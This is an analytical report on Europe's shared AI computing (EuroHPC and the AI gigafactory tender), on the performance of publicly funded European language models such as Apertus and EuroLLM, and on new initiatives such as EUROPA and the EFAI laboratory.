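ESA's rules offer a stronger model. Participants in an optional programme can agree unanimously at the start that any country that leaves must still pay its full share of the initial budget, whereas normally it would have to pay only for the phase already under way. That clause would be most useful to an AI laboratory before the first large chip order, when a withdrawal could leave the remaining members unable to pay for the chips.

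## How does Europe buy computing power together, and is it enough?

European governments buy supercomputers together through EuroHPC, whose members are the European Commission and more than 30 countries. EuroHPC pays up to half the cost of its largest machines and owns them. A country or group of countries provides the site for each machine, pays the rest and operates it. JUPITER, at the Jülich centre in Germany, had a budget of €500 million for its purchase and first years of operation. EuroHPC paid half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid a quarter each. Finland hosts LUMI for a group of about ten countries.

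EuroHPC and the host countries divide the computing time roughly in proportion to what they paid. Researchers and companies from any participating country can apply for EuroHPC's share. Outside experts review the scientific applications, and EuroHPC aims to provide access within four months, or six for the largest projects.

Successful applicants still share the machine. They submit jobs to a queue, and software assigns chips as they become free. A job usually has to stop after a day or two, so a team training a model saves its progress and joins the queue again. This system keeps the chips busy and suits scientists who need a few hundred for a short time.

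EuroHPC takes about two years to get from a purchase contract to a working machine, and choosing the host adds another year or more.

| System | Host chosen | Purchase contract | Opened | Contract to opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI, Finland | June 2019 | October 2020 | June 2022 | 20 months |
| JUPITER, Germany | June 2022 | October 2023 | September 2025 | 23 months |
| Alice Recoque, France | June 2023 | November 2025 | Due in 2027 | At least 14 months |

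In 2024 xAI installed 100,000 H100 chips in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days. It ran gas turbines on the site while it waited for a full grid connection, and a European public body would struggle to get approval to do the same. JUPITER has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s, according to EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026). EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) reports that JUPITER was among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers in November 2026. But that ranking leaves out most of the AI companies' clusters because their owners do not enter them.

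EuroHPC has also set up AI Factories, which combine a new or upgraded supercomputer with staff who help companies use it. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) counts 19 of them, along with 13 smaller "antennas", and describes their support for start-ups and small companies as free. The EU and the host countries split the cost equally, according to Lockwood. Access is much faster than for scientific projects. EuroHPC aims to answer requests for up to 50,000 GPU hours within a few working days and larger ones within about two weeks. On H100s, 50,000 hours provide about 7 × 10^22 operations, which is plenty for a company adapting an existing model to its own data but less than a thousandth of a 10^26-operation training run.

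### From four gigafactories to seven

In February 2025, at an AI summit in Paris, Ursula von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for four AI gigafactories, each with about 100,000 of the latest AI chips. By June, companies and public bodies had sent the Commission 76 expressions of interest. The EU later raised the number of sites to seven because of this response, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*.

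EuroHPC had no mandate to support privately led data centres of this kind. The Commission proposed a change to EuroHPC's founding regulation in July 2025, and the Council adopted it in January 2026. In earlier guidance, EuroHPC had planned to open the call for bids in February 2026 or later. The call opened on 30 July, almost 18 months after von der Leyen's speech.

The call offers up to €10 billion of public money, half from the EU and half from national governments, and the Commission expects at least €20 billion from private investors. The call has separate competitions for medium-sized sites (Lot 1) and large ones (Lot 2). Each site would open with part of its capacity and expand once more public money became available.

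| | Medium-sized sites (Lot 1) | Large sites (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum capacity at opening, in H100 equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum capacity after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site at opening | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money per site for expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| National money | At least as much as the EU's | At least as much as the EU's |

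Only the large gigafactory sites must have at least the computing power of 100,000 H100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. About 40,000 Blackwell chips would be enough. This minimum is lower than the one Stan (2026) reported in July in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, which was at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips at every site. Bidders may build more, and the scoring rewards newer chips, but the EU's payment is capped.

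Most of the public money is also uncertain. The EU has committed only €1 billion, which national governments must match. The other €4 billion of EU money depends on the 2028–2034 budget, which governments have not yet agreed on.

### Buying time instead of machines

The amended regulation allowed the EU to support a gigafactory either by paying part of the cost of the computing equipment at the start or by promising to buy computing time later. EuroHPC's earlier guidance would have let each bidder choose, but the final call offers only the second option.

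A consortium that wins a contract therefore has to finance the whole site itself. It has up to 18 months to get the first chips working and pass a technical audit. The EU and national governments start paying only after that, in instalments over five years. This protects taxpayers well, because they pay nothing while a site is delayed or if it never works. By contrast, governments had already spent heavily on Galileo and Rhea1 when those projects ran into trouble.

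The EU's payments cannot exceed 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment. Governments must at least match the EU, so together they normally pay the equivalent of 34%. The consortium would have to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment for a large site to receive its full €1 billion from the EU. Yet the total investment in a gigafactory is €4–5 billion or more, according to estimates in the tender specifications. Across all seven sites, the full €5 billion of EU money would require about €29 billion of equipment, close to the €30 billion in the headlines. But companies would have to raise all of that at the start, because the €10 billion of public money would reach them only later, as income.

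Deutsche Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, said in November 2026 that his investors could not finance a gigafactory on these terms. According to Bernhard's *Ausverkauft*, Höttges had expected public customers to fill 30–35% of a site, but calculated that they would fill 10–15% at most. The 34% covers only the computing equipment, but an operator's income must also pay for the building, electricity and staff.

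A rough calculation supports him. A large site would receive at least €400 million of firm public money over five years, or €80 million a year. At an assumed €2 per H100 hour, that would buy 40 million hours a year, equal to running about 4,600 H100s constantly, or 11% of the site's minimum capacity at opening. Across all seven sites, the firm public money would buy about 200 million hours a year, equal to 23,000 H100s. The first phase would therefore give public users additional computing power roughly equal to JUPITER's.

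Public buyers could not use all of that time for training, because the first contracts require them to take 40% of their time at the large sites, and 50% at the medium-sized ones, as ready-made AI services. These are mainly for public offices and small companies that want to use a model without building one. If both kinds of service cost the same, about 110 million hours a year would remain for developing and training models, and EFAI alone expects to use 100 million.

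Operators would have to find other customers for the rest of the site. Deutsche Telekom's experience suggests that some exist. In February 2026 it opened a smaller, privately run AI data centre in Munich, with Siemens and Daimler Truck among its users. By November it had sold all the capacity and announced plans to double the number of chips. A gigafactory would need far more such customers.

The tender specifications therefore allow large cloud companies, including American ones, to rent capacity as "anchor customers". The services they sell from a gigafactory "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty", although the operator must still screen their users. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories*, by Open Future, a European think tank, points out that the most likely customers are the companies the EU wants to depend on less. This matters mainly when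 capacity is short, because an operator would then have good reason to prefer Microsoft's long contract to a public laboratory's shorter one.

### The missing national money

National governments were supposed to commit their share before the call opened. Those that had not finished their 2026 budgets could promise it provisionally and confirm six weeks before bids closed. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform lists 18 countries that had signed the joint purchasing agreement by the launch. Romania, where a consortium had prepared a bid, was not among them.

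Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. EuroHPC moved the deadline to 3 December for large sites and, on 5 November, extended it to 4 February 2027 for medium-sized sites. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that the extension for medium-sized sites gives governments time to finish their budget procedures and commit money.

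The sums that delayed the programme are small. A country hosting a medium-sized site has to find €100 million for the first phase, payable over five years. France planned to contribute €100 million, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*. This would match the EU's money for a medium-sized site, but a large site would need another €100 million from France or a partner. Portugal was prepared to spend up to €200 million on computing time at a site in Sines, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026).

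EuroHPC has not yet announced on its call page whether it received any bids by the 3 December deadline. Spain was a likely bidder. In September, Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) described the Spanish consortium, which includes Telefónica and Santander, as far from meeting the EU's timetable. But by mid-November the Catalan government had approved the sale of land at Móra la Nova, and Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026) reported that the consortium had to submit its project by 3 December. Deutsche Telekom had still not decided to invest when Höttges criticised the terms.

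Nokia and four other companies plan to bid for an AI gigafactory with linked sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). EuroHPC's rules limit the harm from splitting a project this way, because at least one site must eventually have 75,000 H100 equivalents, enough for serious training. The EU divides its purchases among smaller sites according to their number of chips, so each country gets a return.

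### How far behind would the gigafactories be?

EuroHPC expects to choose the winners in early 2027, though the new deadline makes that difficult for medium-sized sites. Construction can take up to 18 months, so the first gigafactories should open by late 2028. The expansion could begin only after the next EU budget takes effect in January 2028. A consortium would then have up to a year to complete it, so full capacity is unlikely before 2029.

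At their minimum sizes, the seven gigafactories would open with a combined 220,000 H100 equivalents and grow to 600,000. OpenAI had 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If its capacity doubled each year, which is much slower than it has been growing, OpenAI would have 13.6 million by the end of 2028, and the gigafactories' combined opening capacity would be less than 2% of that.

The minimums may understate what companies will build. Lockwood reports that AION, a French consortium led by the cloud company Scaleway, plans to fit the equivalent of 288,000 H100s into 200 megawatts. The call requires the seven expanded sites to have at least 930 megawatts in total. At AION's planned efficiency, they could hold about 1.3 million H100 equivalents. That would be a large increase for Europe, but less computing power than OpenAI had in 2025. It would also be spread over at least seven sites and thousands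 of customers.

The leading companies also have much larger single clusters. The main cluster that Anthropic rents from xAI has computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s. Amazon's Project Rainier, which Anthropic also uses, had nearly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in October 2025, equal to roughly 330,000 H100s. Either cluster has more computing power than all seven gigafactories combined would need to open.

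### Sharing a cluster or holding one

A developer with exclusive use of JUPITER could do a lot with it. The table shows how long a run of 10^26 operations would take, again assuming the chips run at 40% of their 16-bit speed.

| Computing power | H100 equivalents | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| All of JUPITER | 24,000 | 4 months |
| A large gigafactory at opening, minimum size | 40,000 | 10 weeks |
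| Public users' part of that gigafactory | 4,600 | 21 months |
| A large gigafactory after expansion, minimum size | 100,000 | 4 weeks |
| Anthropic's 300,000 from xAI | 300,000 | 10 days |

Europe could therefore have trained a model of this size in 2026 if EuroHPC and the German government had given one team all of JUPITER for four months. Climate scientists, physicists and hundreds of other users would have had to wait. The team would also have needed more time beforehand for experiments.

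Gigafactories could avoid this conflict if public buyers could save up their hours and use the whole site at once. The tender specifications mention such an arrangement for training very large models, but the operator has to provide it only "on a best-efforts basis". The operator could refuse if commercial customers had already booked the chips, so a frontier developer cannot plan its year around the arrangement.

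A public laboratory could instead become an anchor customer and reserve a cluster by contract, as the cloud companies may. At €2 an hour, 40,000 H100s would cost about €700 million a year, well over the roughly €400 million a year that the EU and governments have firmly promised to all seven gigafactories. The laboratory would control when it used the chips, and its contract would give the operator the steady income that Höttges says is missing. But officials would have to favour one developer over many smaller users in a programme they designed to serve as many users as possible.

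### American chips

Nearly all of the chips in this plan would come from American companies. JUPITER uses Nvidia's, while LUMI and Alice Recoque use AMD's. The gigafactory rules require that European companies control the project's lead partner and that its operating data stay under EU law. Projects should also have a European software system within four years of opening. The rules only encourage bidders to introduce European chips later, because no European company yet sells a competitive chip for training large models.

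The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give gigafactories "seamless access" to chips, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. The letters follow a trade deal of August 2025, in which the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to align its technology security rules with American ones. The United States promised to try to make exports easier once those rules were in place. The letters may help European buyers get a place in the queue when chips are scarce, but they cannot bind the US government.

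In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have given 10 EU members almost unrestricted access to advanced AI chips. It would have limited each of the other 17, including Poland and Portugal, to roughly 50,000 chips through 2027, although data centre operators could have applied for more. A gigafactory in Sines would have exceeded Portugal's basic limit. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, but the rule showed that an American government was willing to treat EU countries differently from one another.

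A chip embargo would hurt more slowly than losing access to a model. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone within hours, but chips already delivered to Jülich would keep working. The laboratory would lose access to new chips, some spare parts and software updates, and would fall behind over a year or two as others upgraded. Buying from both Nvidia and AMD protects against shortages at one company but not against export controls, since both must obey the US government.

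Europe has some power to retaliate. ASML is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips, and the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for those machines. TSMC, which manufactures most of Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips, could not expand its most advanced production for long without new machines from ASML. If the American government cut off Europe's chips, it would risk its own companies' future supply.

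Europe would find that power difficult to use, however. TSMC could keep running the machines it has, so a ban on new ones would take months or years to have its full effect. A ban on spare parts and repairs would work faster. The resulting shortage would affect Europe too. ASML makes the machines' light sources in San Diego, which gives Washington control over an essential part. The Dutch government, not the Commission, decides on the export licences. So far, it is mostly the United States that has applied pressure, persuading the Netherlands to restrict ASML's sales to China.

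ASML is therefore more useful for deterring a long embargo than for coping with a short one. To get through a short embargo, a public developer would need enough chips already installed to finish its current model and train the next. Under the present plan, it would own none of the chips in the gigafactories and would have no guaranteed right to use a whole cluster.

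## How good are the AI models that European public money has paid for?

European researchers have trained language models on public supercomputers since 2022. France paid for most of BLOOM, the EU for much of EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM, and Switzerland for Apertus. All four projects aimed to build multilingual models that outsiders could inspect, and none tried to match the best commercial models. The EU began funding an attempt to match them in June 2026, when the Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA.

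### Four open models

BigScience, a group of more than 1,000 volunteer researchers coordinated by the company Hugging Face, released BLOOM in July 2022. French public agencies gave the project computing time worth about €3 million on Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris. The model covers 46 human languages and has 176 billion parameters, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-3. It was trained on about two tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. Less than three weeks after training began, DeepMind published evidence that about 20 tokens per parameter works much better.

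Hoeijmakers (2026) describes EuroLLM as a research collaboration with strong roots in Portugal. EU research grants supported it, and EuroHPC provided time on the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer in Barcelona. The main version has 9 billion parameters and covers 35 languages, including all 24 official EU languages.

Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built the two Apertus models with the national supercomputing centre. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that the larger model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. Training took about 6 million GPU hours on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips.

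OpenEuroLLM started in February 2025 with 20 universities, companies and computing centres and a budget of €37.4 million, of which the EU paid €20.6 million. It announced its first model, Prelude 9B, 22 months later, on 3 December 2026 (Faisal 2026, *Europe's OpenEuroLLM Releases Prelude 9B, Its First Fully Open AI Model*). OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* reports that the team trained the model on about 10 trillion tokens, using 1,024 chips on the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. The project is also working on a model with 32 billion parameters, according to its website.

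The table compares the four models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing scores 25%. The compute figures, except the one for Apertus, are based on six operations per parameter per token. The dollar values cover only the final training run, at the H100 rental prices used earlier.

| Model | Released | Public support | Training compute | MMLU | Best model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
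| BLOOM, 176B | July 2022 | Computing time worth about €3 million | 4 × 10^23 | About 30% | 69% (Google's PaLM) |
| EuroLLM, 9B | December 2024 | EU grants; run worth about $0.3–1.1 million | 2 × 10^23 | 55% | About 92% (OpenAI's o1) |
| Apertus, 70B | September 2025 | Swiss federal funds; run worth about $10–34 million | 6.7 × 10^24 | 70% | About 90% |
| Prelude, 9B | December 2026 | €20.6 million for the whole project | 5 × 10^23 | No comparable score | No comparable score |

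Developers test their models in slightly different ways, so small differences mean little, but these gaps are large. Almost three years after ChatGPT appeared, Apertus scored about the same as GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT's first version. Training Apertus took about a third as many operations as training GPT-4. Prelude cannot yet compete on the coding and agent tests that matter most to the leading developers, because OpenEuroLLM has released only the result of the first training stage, which continues a text but does not follow instructions. A version that follows instructions should come out within weeks.

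### Openness, compliance and languages

Apertus and OpenEuroLLM have largely achieved their aim of openness. Both published their code, intermediate versions of their models, and either the training data or the means to rebuild it. OpenEuroLLM is still preparing the data from the last part of training. Other researchers can therefore check what data the models were trained on and repeat the work. Most open-weight developers publish only the finished parameters.

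The Apertus team also did unusually thorough work on legal compliance. Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages they may copy. The team applied the permissions in force in January 2025 to older copies of the web too, removing the pages of publishers who had since opted out. It also filtered out personal information. To stop the model from memorising passages, the team left 2% of tokens out of the error calculation during training. The model then could not reproduce passages word for word, even ones it had seen 128 times.

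Compliance probably did not reduce performance much. In a separate study with small models, some of the same researchers found that respecting publishers' opt-outs had almost no effect on general knowledge, though it did more harm in specialised fields such as biomedicine.

The results on languages are more mixed. Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared their models with others after the first training stage, so Apertus scores lower on MMLU here than in the table above. Global-MMLU is a translated version of MMLU, INCLUDE tests local knowledge in 44 languages, XCOPA tests common-sense reasoning in several languages, and SwitzerlandQA is a test the team wrote itself.

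| Model | MMLU | Global-MMLU | INCLUDE | XCOPA | SwitzerlandQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 65.2 | 58.2 | 57.0 | 69.8 | 60.2 |
| Apertus 8B | 61.6 | 55.3 | 54.8 | 66.5 | 62.1 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 55.0 | 46.6 | 43.0 | 61.1 | 58.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B (American, fully open) | 71.9 | 57.4 | 50.6 | 60.1 | 62.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (American, open-weight) | 75.9 | 69.8 | 64.1 | 66.7 | 68.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Chinese, open-weight) | 83.3 | 77.0 | 69.7 | 68.2 | 72.7 |

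Apertus 70B had the best XCOPA score of any model tested and beat every other fully open model on INCLUDE. But Qwen2.5, which the Chinese company Alibaba had released a year earlier, answered questions about Switzerland more accurately. A Swiss office that wanted correct answers in German or Italian would have done better with Qwen2.5, unless it also needed to know where the training data came from.

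OpenEuroLLM reports that Prelude ranks among the strongest open models it tested on multilingual benchmarks. English, mathematics and code made up 80% of Prelude's training data, which is surprising for a project dedicated to linguistic diversity. By comparison, about 40% of the text used to train Apertus was non-English. Prelude's design also closely follows Alibaba's Qwen 3, which is sensible engineering but makes the model weaker evidence of European independence.

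None of these projects made safety its main purpose. On HarmBench, which measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, Apertus 70B complied 32% of the time, compared with 39% for Llama 3.3 70B, 11% for Qwen2.5 72B and 6% for EuroLLM 9B. The Apertus team chose not to train its models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, so the team left that protection to whoever runs the model. The team did check by hand whether its models would help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, and found nothing that justified delaying the release. This approach was reasonable for a model years behind the frontier, but it would be much riskier for one close to it.

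### Why Apertus trailed a model of the same size

Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released 14 months before Apertus, has the same number of parameters and was trained on about the same number of tokens, so the two final runs took similar amounts of compute. Yet Llama scored 11 points higher on MMLU, 12 higher on Global-MMLU and 7 higher on INCLUDE. A shortage of chips for the final run cannot explain the gap. Apertus's focus on languages cannot explain it either, because Llama also did better on two of the three multilingual tests.

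The results for the smaller versions suggest that something went wrong in scaling up Apertus. Moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised Apertus's MMLU score by less than 4 points, while the equivalent step raised Llama's by more than 12. On SwitzerlandQA, the larger Apertus model did worse than the smaller one.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that they set the learning rate too low. This rate controls how much each training step changes the model's parameters, and the schedule left no time for experiments on how to choose it for a large model. The team also switched to 8-bit numbers partway through, which made training 26% faster, but the model's errors rose sharply after about 300 billion tokens and they had to switch back. Faulty software and slow storage interrupted earlier runs. The learning rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Meta had already trained several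 generations of large models, could run many more experiments, and may have used better data, which it did not publish.

OLMo 2, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, beat Apertus by nearly 7 points on the English exam with about a fifth of the training compute. Its data and code are also public, so openness does not explain Apertus's lower score. Apertus did better on all three multilingual tests, so its focus on languages had some benefit.

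### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The Commission had already run a smaller competition for computing time, the Large AI Grand Challenge. Its four winners had 12 months to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*. One of them, the Latvian company Tilde, released such a model in September 2025, about 15 months after the winners were announced.

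The European Commission's Frontier AI Grand Challenge, launched on 13 February 2026, raised the minimum model size to 400 billion parameters. The Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) promised one winner up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year to train an open model that would "outperform state-of-the-art systems on a range of relevant tasks". The Commission did not name the tasks in its announcement.

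Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026) states that a private company established and controlled in the EU had to lead each bid, and that applicants needed experience of developing models with more than 100 billion parameters. These rules prevented the universities behind Apertus and EuroLLM from leading a bid and left very few European companies eligible. The listed prize is computing time and technical support, so the winner has to find the money for its researchers elsewhere.

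Bids closed on 13 April, and the Commission announced the winner, the EUROPA consortium, on 19 June, a few weeks later than planned. The Italian company Domyn leads the consortium (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The German research organisation Fraunhofer is also taking part (Petryszyn, *Unia Europejska chce mieć swój ChatGPT*, 2026), through two of its institutes, IAIS and IIS, according to 葉 (*歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*, 2026). IAIS is also a partner in OpenEuroLLM.

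As of 30 October, EUROPA planned to release an open-source model in 2027 with about 500 billion parameters, covering all 24 official EU languages. It had not yet released any version. On 20 October, Domyn released a model of its own, Domyn Edge, which has 4 billion parameters and was trained on Leonardo.

The 400-billion-parameter minimum is a poor test of whether a model is near the frontier. heise's *400 Billion Parameter Model* reports that Domyn's earlier models include one with 355 billion parameters and a later one with 263 billion, so the company does not treat a higher parameter count as progress. Stanciuc's *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt* (2026) reports that Domyn compared its larger model with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024.

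### What 2.5% of EuroHPC provides

EuroHPC has not published how many GPU hours the prize contains, so any estimate depends on what counts as EuroHPC's capacity. It had procured 12 supercomputers by February (EuroHPC JU, 2026). JUPITER has 24,000 H100 equivalents, and Leonardo, LUMI and MareNostrum 5 together have roughly 14,000 more. The other working machines add little. A 2.5% share of that 38,000 total is 950 H100 equivalents, or 8.3 million GPU hours a year.

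Apertus gives a realistic rate for converting chip-hours into training operations. Its training took 6.7 × 10^24 operations over 6 million chip-hours, so the chips averaged about 31% of their theoretical 16-bit speed.

| Assumption | Total H100 equivalents | Hours in the prize | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only EuroHPC's half of the machines counts; Apertus's speed | 19,000 | 4.2 million | 5 × 10^24 |
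| All of the machines count; Apertus's speed | 38,000 | 8.3 million | 9 × 10^24 |
| New machines double the total; 40% of theoretical speed | 76,000 | 16.6 million | 2.4 × 10^25 |

The prize therefore probably provides about 10^25 operations, but the true figure could be half that or more than double. EuroHPC also promised only "up to" 2.5%. The middle estimate is less than half the compute used to train GPT-4 and would cost $14–47 million to rent.

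Whether this is enough for a 500-billion-parameter model depends on its design. In an ordinary model, every token uses every parameter, so 9 × 10^24 operations would cover only 3 trillion tokens, a fifth of what Apertus was trained on. The challenge encouraged a design called Mixture-of-Experts, in which each token uses only a few parts of the network. If EUROPA used 30 billion parameters per token, the same compute would cover 50 trillion tokens. The consortium could then train on fewer tokens and have plenty of compute left for experiments.

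In that case, the prize could produce a respectable model. If EUROPA's methods were as good as Anthropic's, it would be about 15 months behind a model trained with ten times the compute, but Apertus is a reason not to assume they would be.

Domyn's own computers could matter more than the prize. Stanciuc reports that the company raised about $1.1 billion, 90% of it as debt, to expand Colosseum, a supercomputer in southern Italy with nearly 6,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 14,000 H100s. A year on Colosseum would provide around 15 times as many GPU hours as the middle estimate of the EuroHPC prize. But Domyn has to repay its lenders, and its reported annual revenue is only in the tens of millions, so it will need most of that capacity for paying customers. Its chief executive, Uljan Sharka, told reporters that the two main obstacles are raising more investment and persuading European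 companies to use European systems.

### Mistral

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, has far more money than OpenEuroLLM, and most of it is private. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 and another €3 billion a year later, at a valuation of more than €21 billion. The €3 billion is 80 times OpenEuroLLM's whole budget, but Anthropic spends about that much on compute and infrastructure in a month.

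Public bodies have helped Mistral too. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the Scaleup Europe Fund co-led the company's 2026 round. The Commission set up this fund of about €5 billion so that large technology companies would not have to raise money abroad. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* also lists the Luxembourg state and Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, among the investors. When Mistral released its first model in 2023, it thanked the operators of Leonardo for computing resources.

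Mistral is the strongest European developer, but it is not at the frontier. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, has 675 billion parameters and uses 41 billion for each token, according to *Top 6 European Large Language Models (LLMs) to Watch in 2026* (Garla, 2026). That exceeds the minimum size the Commission set two months later. At release, it ranked sixth among open-weight models on LMArena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers. Mistral has since released newer models, including Medium 3.5, but a Chinese company still had the best open-weight model in December 2026.

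Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, fewer than Apertus's training used at its peak. The comparison is rough because Mistral did not say how long the run took, but it suggests that Mistral's advantage came less from the size of its final cluster than from the staff, data and earlier models its investors had paid for.

### Money, organisation or purpose

None of the public projects before EUROPA reached the frontier, because none of them was trying to. Lack of money kept EuroLLM and Prelude small. It also limits any European developer that does aim for the frontier, because tens of millions of euros cannot pay for the experiments behind a frontier model.

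Apertus is the clearest example of an organisational problem. Its team had enough chips to match Llama's final training run but not enough time to learn how to use them well. The same team would probably do better on a second attempt, and Mistral has had several attempts. But European funders have tended to start new projects, each with different partners and its own deadline. EUROPA follows this pattern, since it has been given one year of computing time with no commitment to a second year.

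## What kind of laboratory is the European Future AI Initiative?

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) will be a non-profit research laboratory that looks for new ways of building AI. Its founders want to go beyond large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, so it would become a frontier developer only if that research succeeded. The governments behind EFAI plan to support it for five years, while EUROPA has computing time for one.

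Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched EFAI with the European Commission at a technology summit in Paris. Their founding statement, the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes its research as "too long-term for private venture capital alone" and as needing more computing power than universities can provide. The founders want the laboratory to keep top researchers in Europe, practise open science and create new companies.

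### Commitments and plans

| Part of the plan | What the founders announced | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Private partners' contribution | €800 million over five years | A commitment, partly in technology instead of money |
| Rest of the starting budget | Over €200 million, if the €800 million counts towards the "more than €1 billion" total | An announcement |
| Public computing time | 100 million GPU hours a year for five years | A plan |
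| Legal body | An EDIC | Needs approval, which the Commission has promised to speed up |

Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory is expected to start operating in the second quarter of 2027.

The private partners include AMD and Schwarz Digits, the IT arm of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl. *AMD w projekcie EFAI z udziałem Polski* (DYD, 2026), which draws on information from AMD, describes the sum of more than €800 million as budget and technology contributions combined. Donated chips or software would save the laboratory money, but it could not pay salaries with them.

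Even if the whole €800 million were cash, it would come to €160 million a year, less than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every two days in the third quarter of 2026. If all of that €160 million went on staff, it would pay for 320 people at the average cost in Juijn and colleagues' plan, or fewer than 60 at Leicht's figure for leading technical staff.

The computing time may be worth more than the money. At the rental prices used earlier, 500 million GPU hours would cost between about $0.9 billion and $2.9 billion. It would also be hard to deliver, because 100 million hours a year would take up nearly all of the German half of JUPITER. New machines should help. Rißka reports in *LUMI AI Factory* that Finland's €388 million successor to LUMI should start work in 2027, when France expects to open Alice Recoque.

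Both new machines use AMD chips, and the French company Bull is supplying the Finnish one. *Bull und Schwarz Digits* (2026) announced a plan by the two companies to build European AI and cloud infrastructure together. EFAI's private partners therefore have a commercial interest in the equipment it uses. That gives them a reason to keep paying, but the laboratory will need to be free to choose another supplier's chips if its researchers prefer them.

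### From "frontier" to "future"

France, Germany and the Commission announced the project in November 2025 as the European Frontier AI Initiative. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*, they wanted it to be the best-funded non-profit of its kind in the world. It would develop models that were more capable, more reliable and closer to European values, and hand its successful projects to private investors once those investors were ready.

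They planned to launch it in late March 2026, and 30 leading researchers had backed it by January, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*. In February, Bertuzzi's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (2026) described an internal document with four early research priorities:

- Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error
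- Agentic AI, which carries out tasks of many steps
- Physical AI, which controls robots and other machines
- World models, which predict how a scene or an environment will change

The first two are hardly alternatives to today's language models, since the leading companies already use reinforcement learning in the second stage of training and sell agents. EFAI would compete directly with them in both fields unless its researchers found a very different approach.

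In February, the project still had no site, leader or agreed funding. It launched about eight months late. By then it had grown from two founding countries to seven and changed "frontier" to "future" in its name.

The new name suggests a longer-term aim and reduces confusion with the Commission's own Frontier AI Initiative, announced in its Apply AI Strategy in October 2025. That initiative is a broader effort to improve the EU's competitiveness, sovereignty and security in frontier AI, and the Commission consults a forum of experts about it. EFAI, which the Commission also supports, is a specific laboratory with seven national sponsors.

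EFAI now has an advisory committee. benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) names one member, Piotr Sankowski, who heads the Polish research institute IDEAS. The choice of director will matter more than the choice of advisers. The Centre for Future Generations recommends someone who can build a research institute quickly and keep governments' support. It cites Matt Clifford's role in founding Britain's AI Safety Institute as a partial model.

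The Centre also asked the founders to concentrate on models that people can understand and control, and to protect sensitive research from theft. It had expected the laboratory to do security-sensitive work in-house. This secrecy is hard to reconcile with open science, since a laboratory cannot publish a method and also keep it from foreign rivals.

### New methods or more computing power

A new method could let a small laboratory match a much larger one. EFAI would have to become 20 to 70 times as efficient to make up for the difference between its computing time and what Anthropic used for research in the first half of 2026.

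*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a sixfold annual improvement. At that rate, the required gain equals about 20 to 28 months of progress by the whole field, which EFAI would have to make alone. If Anthropic's computing keeps growing fourfold a year, the required gain will rise to around 80 to 280 times by the time EFAI opens.

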